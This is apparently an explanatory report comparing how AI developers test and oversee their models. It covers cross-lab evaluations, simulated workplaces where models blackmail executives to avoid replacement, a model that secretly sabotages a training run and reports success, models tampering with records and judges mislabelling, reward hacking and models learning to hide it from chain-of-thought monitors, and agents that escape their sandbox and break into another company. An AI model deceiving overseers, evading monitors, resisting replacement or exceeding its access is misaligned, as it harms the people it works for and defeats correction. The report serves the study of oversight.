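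Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards would also make the comparison less useful, but users would benefit. INPO similarly requires American nuclear plants to act on one another's lessons, but Anthropic decides for itself whether it has complied. The promise applies only when Anthropic has strong evidence that a rival's safeguard works better, so the rival has to publish that evidence or let somebody else test the safeguard.

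Companies also try to influence one another. CyberScoop reported that Amodei intended Anthropic's November delay partly to encourage a broader halt among its competitors. If they follow, nobody will be able to compare the effects of Anthropic's delay with the effects of choices its competitors made independently.

### The case for a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues propose that all companies adopt the same minimum thresholds and measure them the same way, though any company could set stricter ones. Outsiders could then check whether a model had crossed a threshold, and no company could gain an advantage by choosing one that its models were unlikely to reach. The proposal would also help the industry learn, because two safeguards are easier to compare when the same level of danger triggers both.

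Leading companies seem willing to consider a common rule. Amodei has suggested that a new law could let a federal AI centre decide when a pause is warranted. OpenAI's leaders have called for shared limits that developers could exceed only after showing that their safeguards work, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of their post. They argue that a company that holds back alone can fall behind. A common rule would give companies less excuse for clauses that depend on what competitors do.

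Putting a number on the harm is difficult. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised cybercrime by 1% would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion a year. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, and 1% of that is $166 million.

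The chance that an attack succeeds is just as sensitive, because an attacker usually has to complete several stages and the chances at each stage are multiplied together. With five stages, an attack succeeds 33% of the time if the chance of passing each stage is 80%, and 59% of the time if it is 90%. Two testers who disagree modestly about each stage would therefore disagree widely about the harm. The researchers present their own values as illustrations and want better data to replace them.

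For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number, and their method could only identify what was missing. A common threshold set now would therefore be a guess, and if it was wrong, every company would make the same mistake, as with the icing standard for aircraft. A minimum that was too low could also give companies an excuse to do no more than it required.

They had more success with automated AI research, for which they propose a threshold based on how fast AI is progressing. They think this covers the wording of all three companies. Anthropic's experience suggests some caution, though. Its own threshold is a doubling of the rate of progress, and it revised the definition in April and again in July because the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize". If the whole industry had adopted the February wording, fixing it would have required competitors to agree,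 instead of a decision by one board.

It is therefore reasonable to let companies try different thresholds while nobody knows which are right. David and Rothwell's argument that variety in reactors is useful only if somebody compares the results applies here too. The companies could start with the proposal's shared measurements and keep their current thresholds. If two models then got similar results on the same cyber tests and only one company tightened its safeguards, outsiders would know that the difference came from the policies.

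## OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

Companies can compare their safeguards without agreeing on thresholds, for example by testing each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in June and July 2025 and published the results on 27 August.

### What each company tested

Each company ran its internal tests on models that the other had released. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and reported their scores alongside those of four of its own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic tested the same four. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The two Claude models can answer with or without this step.

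Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside their models so that these would not interrupt the tests. The results therefore reflect how the companies trained the models, but not all of the protections in normal use.

OpenAI mostly used ready-made questions and prompts, plus 13 simulated tasks it had designed with the evaluator Apollo Research. Anthropic relied more on long simulated conversations. According to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, agents built on Claude generated thousands of interactions with the models. Another agent carried out 50 open-ended investigations of each model, at about 100 turns per investigation. Anthropic's staff also wrote fictional scenarios in which a model had the chance to do something harmful, such as blackmail someone or leak documents.

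### Declining to answer or getting it wrong

The companies' models differed most clearly on factual questions. OpenAI asked them about real people's lives and gave them SimpleQA, a set of short questions that each have one correct answer, without letting them look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions, so they made few false statements. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and they got more questions right but also many more wrong.

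When they did answer SimpleQA questions, o3 and the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones. In separate tests, OpenAI had measured o3 at 49% right and 51% wrong. For illustration, compare that with a model that declines 70% of the questions and gets half of the rest right:

| Per 100 questions | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 49 | 51 | 0 |
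| Declines 70% | 15 | 15 | 70 |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two models are about equally useful. The cautious model is better if wrong answers do twice as much harm, and the other is better if they do half as much.

OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their uncertainty. If a model declined the questions it was most likely to get wrong, most of its remaining answers should be right. But Sonnet 4 declined 81% of the questions about music and still got only a quarter of the others right. Either it estimated its uncertainty poorly or it had learned very little about music.

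OpenAI's o3 was sometimes more cautious than Anthropic's models. In Anthropic's tests, it wrongly refused to help more often than any other model, in about 4% of extreme cases, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4.

### Misuse, flattery and conflicting instructions

In Anthropic's tests, three of OpenAI's models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini) helped simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. The Claude models and o3 were much more reluctant.

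All the models showed some sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with users to please them. In the most worrying cases, a model at first challenged a simulated user's delusions and later endorsed them. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 did this most often. o3 did better than Opus 4 on most of Anthropic's measures.

OpenAI tested how the models handle conflicting instructions. A business that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users may try to override. In one test the system prompt contained a secret password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores for protecting it. In longer conversations, where users pressed the models to break their instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3. The Claude models did worse than o3 and o4-mini in broader tests of whether users could get around a model's safety training.

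### What caused the differences

The exchange showed that the models behaved differently, but it did not show which safety method was responsible. Opus 4 and o3 differed in training data, size, reasoning and safety training, and any of these could explain a gap between their scores.

Neither company's models did consistently better than the other's, which suggests that neither company simply had a better safety method. OpenAI's o3 was one of the models least willing to help with misuse, while its o4-mini was one of the most willing. OpenAI also ran 13 simulated tasks, 100 times each, that gave models an opportunity to deceive their supervisors. The two companies' results were almost the same overall, with o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 deceiving least often and o4-mini and Opus 4 doing poorly.

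The cleanest comparison in the exchange was between Opus 4 with reasoning on and with reasoning off, because its size and training were the same in both cases. It deceived its supervisors more with reasoning on. The Claude models also did better with reasoning off in one of the tests of safety training. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that reasoning models tended to do best across the exercise. That may be true of the models it tested, but those models differed in much more than reasoning.

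OpenAI's models can take instructions through a separate "developer message", which Claude doesn't have. OpenAI left it out of the main comparison to make the tests fairer, but this also removed one of the differences in design. In a test where the model had to tutor a student in mathematics without giving away the answers, GPT-4.1's score rose to above 0.75 and o3's to above 0.98, where 1 is perfect, when OpenAI included the developer message. Someone choosing a model for a real tutoring service would want to know these scores.

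### How a test can favour one company

A company's models may do well on its own tests because it has used those tests to improve them, or badly because it has searched hardest for their weaknesses. OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions replayed conversations in which people had looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so OpenAI expected Claude to do well on it.

Suppose two models each fail on 5% of all possible questions, and their failures are unrelated. Testers collect 100 questions that the first model fails and then give them to the second. The first model scores 0 and the second about 95, even though they are equally safe. If the testers had started with the second model, the scores would have been reversed.

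The test format and grading can also favour one developer's models. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that went against OpenAI's advice to developers, which may have made OpenAI's reasoning models perform worse. Anthropic also used Claude for much of the scoring, and Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. OpenAI's automatic grader sometimes marked a polite redirection as a failure to refuse, and it did so more often for the Claude models. In one scenario, the Claude models matched o3 once OpenAI accounted for these errors.

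Results are more convincing when they go against the test's likely bias. Anthropic's finding that o3 did better than Opus 4 is an example, because Anthropic chose the questions, the format and the judge. Claude's narrow lead on conflicting instructions is weaker evidence, because OpenAI aimed that test at its own models.

### What the companies did next

Neither company's report shows that the exchange led it to change a model. OpenAI said that Anthropic's findings largely matched its existing priorities and pointed to improvements in GPT-5 on flattery, false answers and misuse. But OpenAI had launched GPT-5 in early August, before the reports came out, and credited the improvements to its own research.

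The exchange had more influence on testing. OpenAI re-examined some of its own tests and concluded that standard tools would make future exchanges easier. Anthropic released its test materials so that others could use them.

Rivals can also stop cooperating at any time. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to its models. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, citing The Information, reported that the two companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement for a second round of tests in 2026. Each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. The agreement would have covered only models already on sale, so neither company could have warned the other about a dangerous model before its release.

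A deal for OpenAI and Anthropic to test each other's models collapsed after reaching the contract stage, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026). In the same month, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with both rivals on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are also giving outside evaluators a bigger role, although *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes doubts about the evaluators' independence and the state of the science.

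### Sixteen models in the same simulated workplace

Testing many companies' models in the same scenario avoids having to compare scores from different tests. Anthropic did this with 16 models from several developers in a study published in June 2025. The researchers placed each model in a fictional company, where it could read sensitive information and send emails without approval. They gave the model harmless goals, then presented it with evidence either that the company planned to replace it or that the company's new direction conflicted with those goals.

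beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reports that models from every developer turned against the company in at least some cases when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. VentureBeat reported that some blackmailed an executive, at rates of up to 96%. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to take actions that led to an executive's death. Fortune (2025) noted that the researchers had designed this scenario so that the model faced both replacement and a conflict over its goal.

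These rates are weak evidence of how often models would do such things in actual use. Anthropic had deliberately removed the harmless ways for a model to reach its goal, and it found that models generally preferred ethical options when they had them. At the time, it knew of no real case of such behaviour.

Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but a low score can be misleading if a model behaves well because it recognises a test. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent being tested, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

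### Shared auditing tools and the results from 2026

Building realistic scenarios by hand takes a lot of work. In 2025 Anthropic released Petri, which it describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. One model, the auditor, plays the users and colleagues. Researchers can run the same scenario on any company's model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a tool that AISI built on top of Petri to simulate a coding agent at work inside an AI company. AISI hopes that more realistic surroundings will make models less likely to recognise a test.

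*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used Petri to test 14 models from six developers, although not every model took every test. In one scenario, the tested model was a research assistant at an AI company that was about to train away a model's ability to report on its own inner states. Managers had overruled the assistant's objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro often sabotaged the training run and told its managers that the run had succeeded. Other models also interfered, but they nearly always told the team.

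In another scenario, the founder of a failing start-up asked an AI agent to remove a record of a suspicious $35,000 payment to himself. The researchers counted how often each model tampered with the company's records.

In another experiment, models acting as judges read transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused on ethical grounds to follow an instruction, such as one to help with mass surveillance. Each judge had to say whether Claude had followed its instructions. The right answer was always "no", but the judge was also told in the prompt that its company would use transcripts labelled "no" to discourage similar behaviour in future models.

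The table compares one model from each developer. The first three columns give the number of runs out of 20, and the last gives the share of 90 judgements.

| Model | Secretly interfered with training | Interfered but told the team | Tampered with records | Gave the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 0 | 5 | 1 | 74% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0 | 7 | 13 | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 11 | 8 | 6 | 1% |
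| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 0 | 3 | 19 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 (DeepSeek) | 0 | 8 | 20 | 12% |
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 1 | 10 | 17 | 14% |

Which company looks worst depends on the test. Google's model did worst on secret sabotage, DeepSeek's on tampering with records and Anthropic's on labelling. In a fourth scenario, no model leaked confidential information to outsiders in more than three of its 20 runs.

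Small samples are one reason not to rank the models. By the rule of three, a model that never sabotaged the training in 20 runs could still do so about 15% of the time. Another reason is that Lynch and colleagues kept adjusting each scenario until it produced interesting failures, and they did most of this work on only a few models.

The sabotage scenario was developed mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may partly explain Gemini's high rate of sabotage. But Opus 4.5 never secretly sabotaged the training, even though the scenario was developed on it too. The fraud scenario was developed mostly on Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. That should have made Opus 4.5 look worse, but it tampered with records in only two of its 20 runs, which makes its good result easier to believe.

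In the labelling experiment, the researchers chose refusals on issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so Anthropic's poor result may not extend to other subjects. The evidence about Claude itself is much better, because the researchers also tested the same model on the same transcripts with a different stated consequence. When the prompt said that the company would discourage the behaviour in transcripts labelled "yes" instead, Opus 4.8's rate of wrong labels fell from 74% to 3%. Only the prompt had changed, so it must have caused the drop.

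When the researchers asked Petri's auditor to label the model it had just tested, under the same kind of threat to refusals, Claude Opus 4.6 as the auditor gave the wrong label in all ten runs and GPT-5.4 in none. Two laboratories could therefore use the same tool on the same model and get different results because they chose different auditors. Lynch and colleagues avoided having Claude grade Claude by using GPT-5.5 to score the sabotage and fraud runs, but this meant that GPT-5.5 graded itself.

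All six models in the 2025 exchange are now old, and the 2026 study did not include OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable. Lynch and colleagues want researchers to build fixed, shared scenarios that don't favour any developer's models. These would also be useful for comparing the companies' next models.

### When different methods fail in the same way

Companies use different methods to train their models to behave well. Anthropic uses constitutional AI, in which a model learns to judge answers against written principles. OpenAI uses deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about its safety rules before it answers. Yet models from every developer in the 2025 workplace study, including Anthropic and OpenAI, behaved harmfully.

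One explanation is that the methods share a weakness. Companies train on much of the same text and reward their models for completing tasks, and either could encourage a model to pursue its goal too persistently. The other explanation is that the scenario was at fault, and may have been, in Eckhardt and Lee's terms, an input on which nearly every version fails. If a scenario offers no harmless way to reach the goal, models could fail it whether their safety methods are good or bad, and then it can't show which methods are better.

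Under either explanation, a company can't fix the failure by copying a rival, because no rival has avoided it. Researchers would do better to look for causes the companies share, and to vary the scenario to see when the harmful behaviour stops.

Anthropic describes a study with more than 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of the scenarios, and so did models from the same company.

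The most useful differences may be those between models from the same company. In the fraud scenario, Google's Gemini 3 Flash tampered with records in 13 of 20 runs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in eight and Opus 4.8 in one. Google and Anthropic know what they changed between those versions, so they can find out what worked much more easily than outsiders can. To confirm it, they would have to retrain a model with only one of the changes and run the scenario again. A rival could then copy a tested method instead of guessing from scores.

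## Three AI companies grade their models' reasoning by accident

OpenAI and Google have each made this kind of comparison by training a model with and without one particular mistake, which is letting the grader that assigns rewards in training see the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all try to avoid this mistake, but in 2026 all three disclosed that they had made it anyway. They made it to different degrees, so their disclosures look like a natural experiment in how much harm it does.

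### Why developers read a model's reasoning

Researchers call this written reasoning the model's chain of thought. Developers teach a model to use it through reinforcement learning, in which a program or another AI model grades the model's attempts at a task and rewards the good ones. Researchers call each attempt an episode or a trajectory. OpenAI says its models learn through this training to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes.

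A model can sometimes get a good grade without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes a model that had to complete a program so that it passed a set of tests, but instead wrote a few lines of code that skipped every test. A person checking 10,000 lines of new code could easily miss this, but the model had first described the plan in its reasoning. In other cases the reasoning contained the words "Let's hack".

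OpenAI had an older model, GPT-4o, check transcripts from a more advanced model's training for cheating. GPT-4o caught far more of it when it could read the advanced model's reasoning as well as its actions.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why a model's reasoning can be so revealing. Monitorability is how well a reader can tell from the reasoning what the model is really doing. Developers normally grade only the result, so the reasoning affects the reward only through the result. Training therefore puts no direct pressure on a model to leave a plan to cheat out of its reasoning, although it would discourage the same words in an answer.

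### What a model learns from a penalty

If a developer penalises a model for writing "Let's hack" in its reasoning, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer cheating or merely by no longer writing about it.

Suppose a model gets one point if the tests pass. An honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and cheating always works. A monitor deducts a point whenever the reasoning mentions cheating. Honest work earns 0.4 points on average and open cheating now earns nothing, so the penalty encourages honesty over open cheating, but cheating without mentioning it still earns a full point.

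OpenAI's experiment had a similar result. When OpenAI penalised reasoning that its monitor flagged, the model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. In one case the model reasoned about an ordinary bug, then removed the check that the test was supposed to make. The monitor saw only the reasoning, so one that also read the code might have caught more.

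OpenAI advised developers not to put strong training pressure on the reasoning of their most advanced models. If a company wants to show users a presentable version of that reasoning, a second model can summarise it.

Anthropic tested a similar danger without any training. It took transcripts of reward hacking that its monitor reliably caught and asked Claude Mythos Preview to rewrite them to make them harder to catch. With one try, the model made every hack somewhat harder to detect, but the monitor still flagged all of them often enough for Anthropic to rate them as severe. With up to 50 tries and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that level. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. If a company accidentally trained a model against its monitor, the model could get feedback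 on far more than 50 tries.

### How much each company relies on the reasoning

OpenAI seems to rely the most on monitoring its models' reasoning. It lists this as one of its layers of defence, together with safety training, behavioural tests and automated code review. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) argues that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than watching a model's actions and answers alone.

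OpenAI also tries to measure monitorability. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, introduces three kinds of test. The first changes something in the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and checks whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the hint affected the answer. The second checks whether the monitor can tell which method the model used, and the third checks whether it can spot a property of the result, such as cheating. The score is the share of real cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, while one that flags everything scores zero.

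Anthropic relies less on its models' reasoning text. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Anthropic's safety claims for Mythos Preview don't depend much on the model's reasoning. (Redwood is a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, and "CoT" is short for chain of thought.) Anthropic also looks for signs of misconduct in the model's internal activity. Even so, it has a rule against training on what its monitors find in the reasoning.

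Google has a similar rule against penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains the reason for the rule using one of the company's own training accidents.

### Anthropic's error in April

Anthropic disclosed its error in April 2026, in a report on the risks of Mythos Preview. In about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes, a technical fault had exposed the model's reasoning to the code that calculates rewards. The affected tasks were operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same fault also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

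Anthropic had also trained Mythos Preview on some examples from earlier models' transcripts, selected with filters that had access to the reasoning. This was another way for training to favour reasoning that looked good.

The 8% includes every episode in which the grading code had access to the reasoning, whether or not the reasoning changed the reward. Code that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would give the same reward whatever the reasoning contained. An AI grader might give a lower mark to an attempt whose reasoning looked dishonest. The share of episodes that put pressure on the reasoning could therefore have been much smaller than 8%.

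Anthropic was unsure how much the fault had affected the model. It thought the fault might plausibly have made the model better at reasoning without writing it down, or at keeping secrets.

In the model's system card, Anthropic judged the written reasoning generally readable and a good guide to what the model would do. But when its researchers examined the model's internal activity, they found a few training episodes in which the model was working out how a grader would score it, with no sign of this in the written reasoning. In one episode, it was working out how to keep the grader from noticing certain actions. Accidentally grading the reasoning could have taught the model to omit such things, but it might have omitted them anyway. Comparing it with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 wouldn't help settle this, because their reasoning was accidentally graded too.

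### Redwood's criticism

Redwood Research's main objection was that this had happened before. An earlier technical error had also exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning had been visible too, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to prevent this. Redwood argued that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing the error in Opus 4.6. Staff at Three Mile Island similarly failed to learn enough from an earlier stuck valve at their own plant.

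Redwood also argued that the larger error would have been easy to find. Someone could have taken 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code received and looked for reasoning in them. If 8% of samples contain it, the chance of missing it in all 100 is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.02%, or about 1 in 4,000.

The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the earlier, smaller error. To find such errors, Redwood suggested an automated test that changes only the reasoning in a transcript and checks whether the reward changes. The test would also avoid flagging cases where the code had access to the reasoning but didn't use it.

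Redwood estimated that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that one person could have set up a process to catch most such faults before training in about two weeks. Redwood admitted that it was speculating about what had happened inside Anthropic, but it suspected that many groups were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could make the mistake, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

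Alongside its criticism, it thanked Anthropic for disclosing the error and accepted that a company that relied little on the reasoning text had less reason to protect that text. It also praised OpenAI for "seemingly succeeding" where Anthropic had failed.

### OpenAI finds the same error

On 8 May, in a post shared by its co-founder Greg Brockman (2026), OpenAI announced that it had found "a limited amount of accidental CoT grading" that affected models it had already released. Redwood had read an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and published its own assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* ("RL" is reinforcement learning).

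OpenAI built a system that automatically detects when training grades a model's reasoning, and used it to scan past training runs. The scan showed that AI graders had been able to read the reasoning of several recent models during part of their training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

OpenAI then looked for damage in two ways. It first compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that couldn't. The two groups agreed with each other about as often as graders without access did when given slightly different instructions, so seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the rewards.

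OpenAI also tracked its monitorability score, which stayed fairly steady over the affected stages of training. It repeated the training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

### Which doubts OpenAI's evidence removed

Redwood Research had no major objections to the monitorability score and mostly agreed with OpenAI's conclusions. The evidence ruled out a large, obvious effect, which had been a real possibility. Redwood estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about OpenAI releasing the affected models.

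The remaining 20% comes from effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's tests to detect. Redwood imagined a case in which 0.1% of the affected trajectories mention a goal of gaining power in their reasoning, and the grader marks down only those. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, that would be 15 trajectories per million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently an arithmetic error). The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without losing it. The monitorability score might not change, because the rest of the reasoning would stay the same.

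The comparison of graders couldn't rule out a small effect from the reasoning. Two graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so a further 1% of disagreement caused by the reasoning would be hard to detect, and 0.1% would be harder still.

Whether such a small effect matters depends on how much training there was. Redwood assumed that weak pressure adds up in proportion. If N is the number of trajectories in which the grader can read the reasoning, and s is the size of the reasoning's effect on the reward compared with the reward's normal variation, then

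effective dose ≈ N × s,

measured in trajectories whose reward depends entirely on the reasoning. Suppose s is 0.0001 and the grader scored 1.5% of the run. In a run of 10 million trajectories, the effective dose is 15, which would probably teach a model very little. In a run of 10 billion it is 15,000, which might teach it a good deal.

OpenAI's comparison of graders puts a limit on s, but the company withheld the scale of its training as commercially sensitive, so outsiders can't calculate the dose. Redwood thought it plausible that even a tiny fraction of OpenAI's training exceeded the amount used in nearly all published experiments on the subject.

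As a partial substitute, OpenAI ran several experiments in which it deliberately graded the reasoning. It reported that all but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and that the traits it examined, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, didn't change substantially. Redwood found this compelling for those traits. But a model might learn to drop a rare, damaging admission much faster than it learns to sound more confident, and Redwood wanted OpenAI to test that directly.

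Redwood estimated about a 3% chance that the error had taught the models to suppress mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even if it had, Redwood expected the reasoning to reveal most attempts to do damage, because a model would still have to work out the steps. OpenAI would mainly have lost evidence about the model's goals. OpenAI could also pass the problem on to new models, since it trains some of them partly on the outputs of older ones.

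How convincing OpenAI's analysis is depends on how much the reader trusts the company. Redwood judged it very reasonable if the missing facts favour OpenAI, but "absolutely not convincing" to someone who suspects the company of selecting favourable evidence. For example, OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but couldn't explain why. Redwood has some reason to stay on good terms with AI companies because it hopes to do more such reviews, but it published its doubts anyway. Its questions also improved the evidence, because OpenAI added answers to the most important ones before publishing.

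An outside evaluator with access to OpenAI's training records could confirm whether the experiments were large enough without disclosing their scale. The FDA did something similar when it announced its conclusion about the FAAH inhibitors without publishing its comparison.

### Google's run in October

Google reported much clearer damage, from a small training run that was not part of any product. According to Dragan and Popa, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon.

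During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks left out of the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

To see what this would mean for a monitor, suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and their number rose by the same 26% as the suspicious features.

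| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the reasoning mentions | 888 | about 801 |
| Hacks it doesn't mention | 112 | about 459 |
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |

In this illustration, the number of hacks never mentioned in the reasoning roughly quadruples, but someone counting suspicious words would see a 61% fall and might conclude that the penalty was working.

Google also had a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the fall, rather than something else about the training. But two small runs can differ by luck, and a larger model might respond differently.

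### Why the disclosures make a poor comparison

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | Several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking | One small experimental run |
| The mistake | Reward code could see the reasoning | AI graders could read the reasoning | A penalty for shortcuts applied to the reasoning |
| Share of training | About 8% of episodes for Mythos Preview | 1.5% of trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking | – |
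| Main evidence | Readability of the reasoning and activity inside the model | Comparison of graders, monitorability score | Hacks that the reasoning didn't mention |
| Reported effect | Uncertain | No clear loss | Share of unmentioned hacks rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

By May it was clear that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had graded some of its models' reasoning. In April, OpenAI's models had looked like an ideal comparison group, because researchers thought they could measure the effect of grading by giving both companies' models the same tests. Since both groups had been exposed to grading, any researcher who had started then would have underestimated its effect.

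The company that graded 1.5% of its episodes could have graded more reasoning in total than the one that graded 8%, so the percentages can't be treated as a small dose and a large one. For example, 1.5% of ten million episodes would be 150,000, while 8% of one million would be 80,000. The kind of grading also matters. Google's penalty targeted the behaviour it measured, whereas OpenAI's graders were apparently little affected by the reasoning they had access to.

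Anthropic's models probably differed from OpenAI's before any accidental grading. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into writing, and that the accidents are not the main reason. He thinks these models don't distinguish sharply between reasoning and answering, and sometimes reason in the answer. Developers normally grade answers during training, so habits the models learn in their answers could spread to their reasoning.

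Cheng reports that Gemini models are better than OpenAI's at controlling what appears in their reasoning when told to, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out, because the test for it didn't exist yet. A model with more control over its reasoning might learn more quickly to leave things out, so the same penalty could do more damage at Google than at OpenAI.

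Comparisons within each company are therefore more informative than those between companies. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment and Google's run, which used different models, penalising the reasoning led to more cheating that a reader of the reasoning would miss. That is fairly good evidence against the practice. OpenAI's analysis of its accident suggests that slight, indirect exposure does no obvious harm. These findings are compatible, but none of the companies has shown how much pressure it takes to make the reasoning misleading.

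### What the companies changed

OpenAI made the most concrete change, since its scanner should catch the same error in future training. OpenAI disclosed its error a month after Anthropic did, but it is unclear whether Anthropic's error prompted OpenAI's search. It is also unclear whether Anthropic or Google has adopted OpenAI's scanner or built its own. Either company could build one without OpenAI's code, because Redwood had already publicly described two suitable checks.

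OpenAI has made it easier to use a common measure. On 23 April, about two weeks after Anthropic's disclosure, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) released the scoring code and most of the test data. If Anthropic ran the tests on Mythos Preview, and Google ran them on models from its two small runs, all three companies would have results on the same scale. Google's figures for its accident in October use its own measures.

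AI companies seem to have adopted the rule against grading models' reasoning more widely than the means of enforcing it. OpenAI published its advice in March 2025, and by late 2026 all three companies had a similar policy. All three also accidentally violated it. If Redwood is right that Anthropic's error came from many teams building training tasks without a central check, other large developers probably have the same weakness. This would be a common-cause failure like those in separately written programs, and a company could not have found it by looking at its rivals' policies.

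A scanner also catches only direct grading. Redwood Research thinks two other causes could plausibly do more damage than OpenAI's accident did: training new models on the outputs of older ones, and habits spreading from graded answers to ungraded reasoning. It therefore warned companies and campaigners against focusing too much on accidental grading.

Companies may also build models that reason less in text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets a model work outside the usual step-by-step reasoning. A developer using it could follow the rule perfectly and still have less of the model's reasoning to read.

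## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and who learned from them

In 2026, OpenAI used monitors to read its models' reasoning during much of its training, but not during the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into another company that July. The models were working as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a command line. Agents from Anthropic, Google and Meta also attacked real organisations during tests that year. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's accident, while Google said nothing publicly about its own accident until a newspaper asked.

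### How OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to 12 May, when an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on an internal server. OpenAI had meant many of these agents to work alone and without internet access. Agents began using the server as a message board, and by the end of May they had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

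OpenAI missed several warnings. One of its teams noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the message board, but those on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents overloaded the server and it failed. The leaders who handled the failure didn't know about the message board, which their repairs happened to erase. By 8 July the agents had built another.

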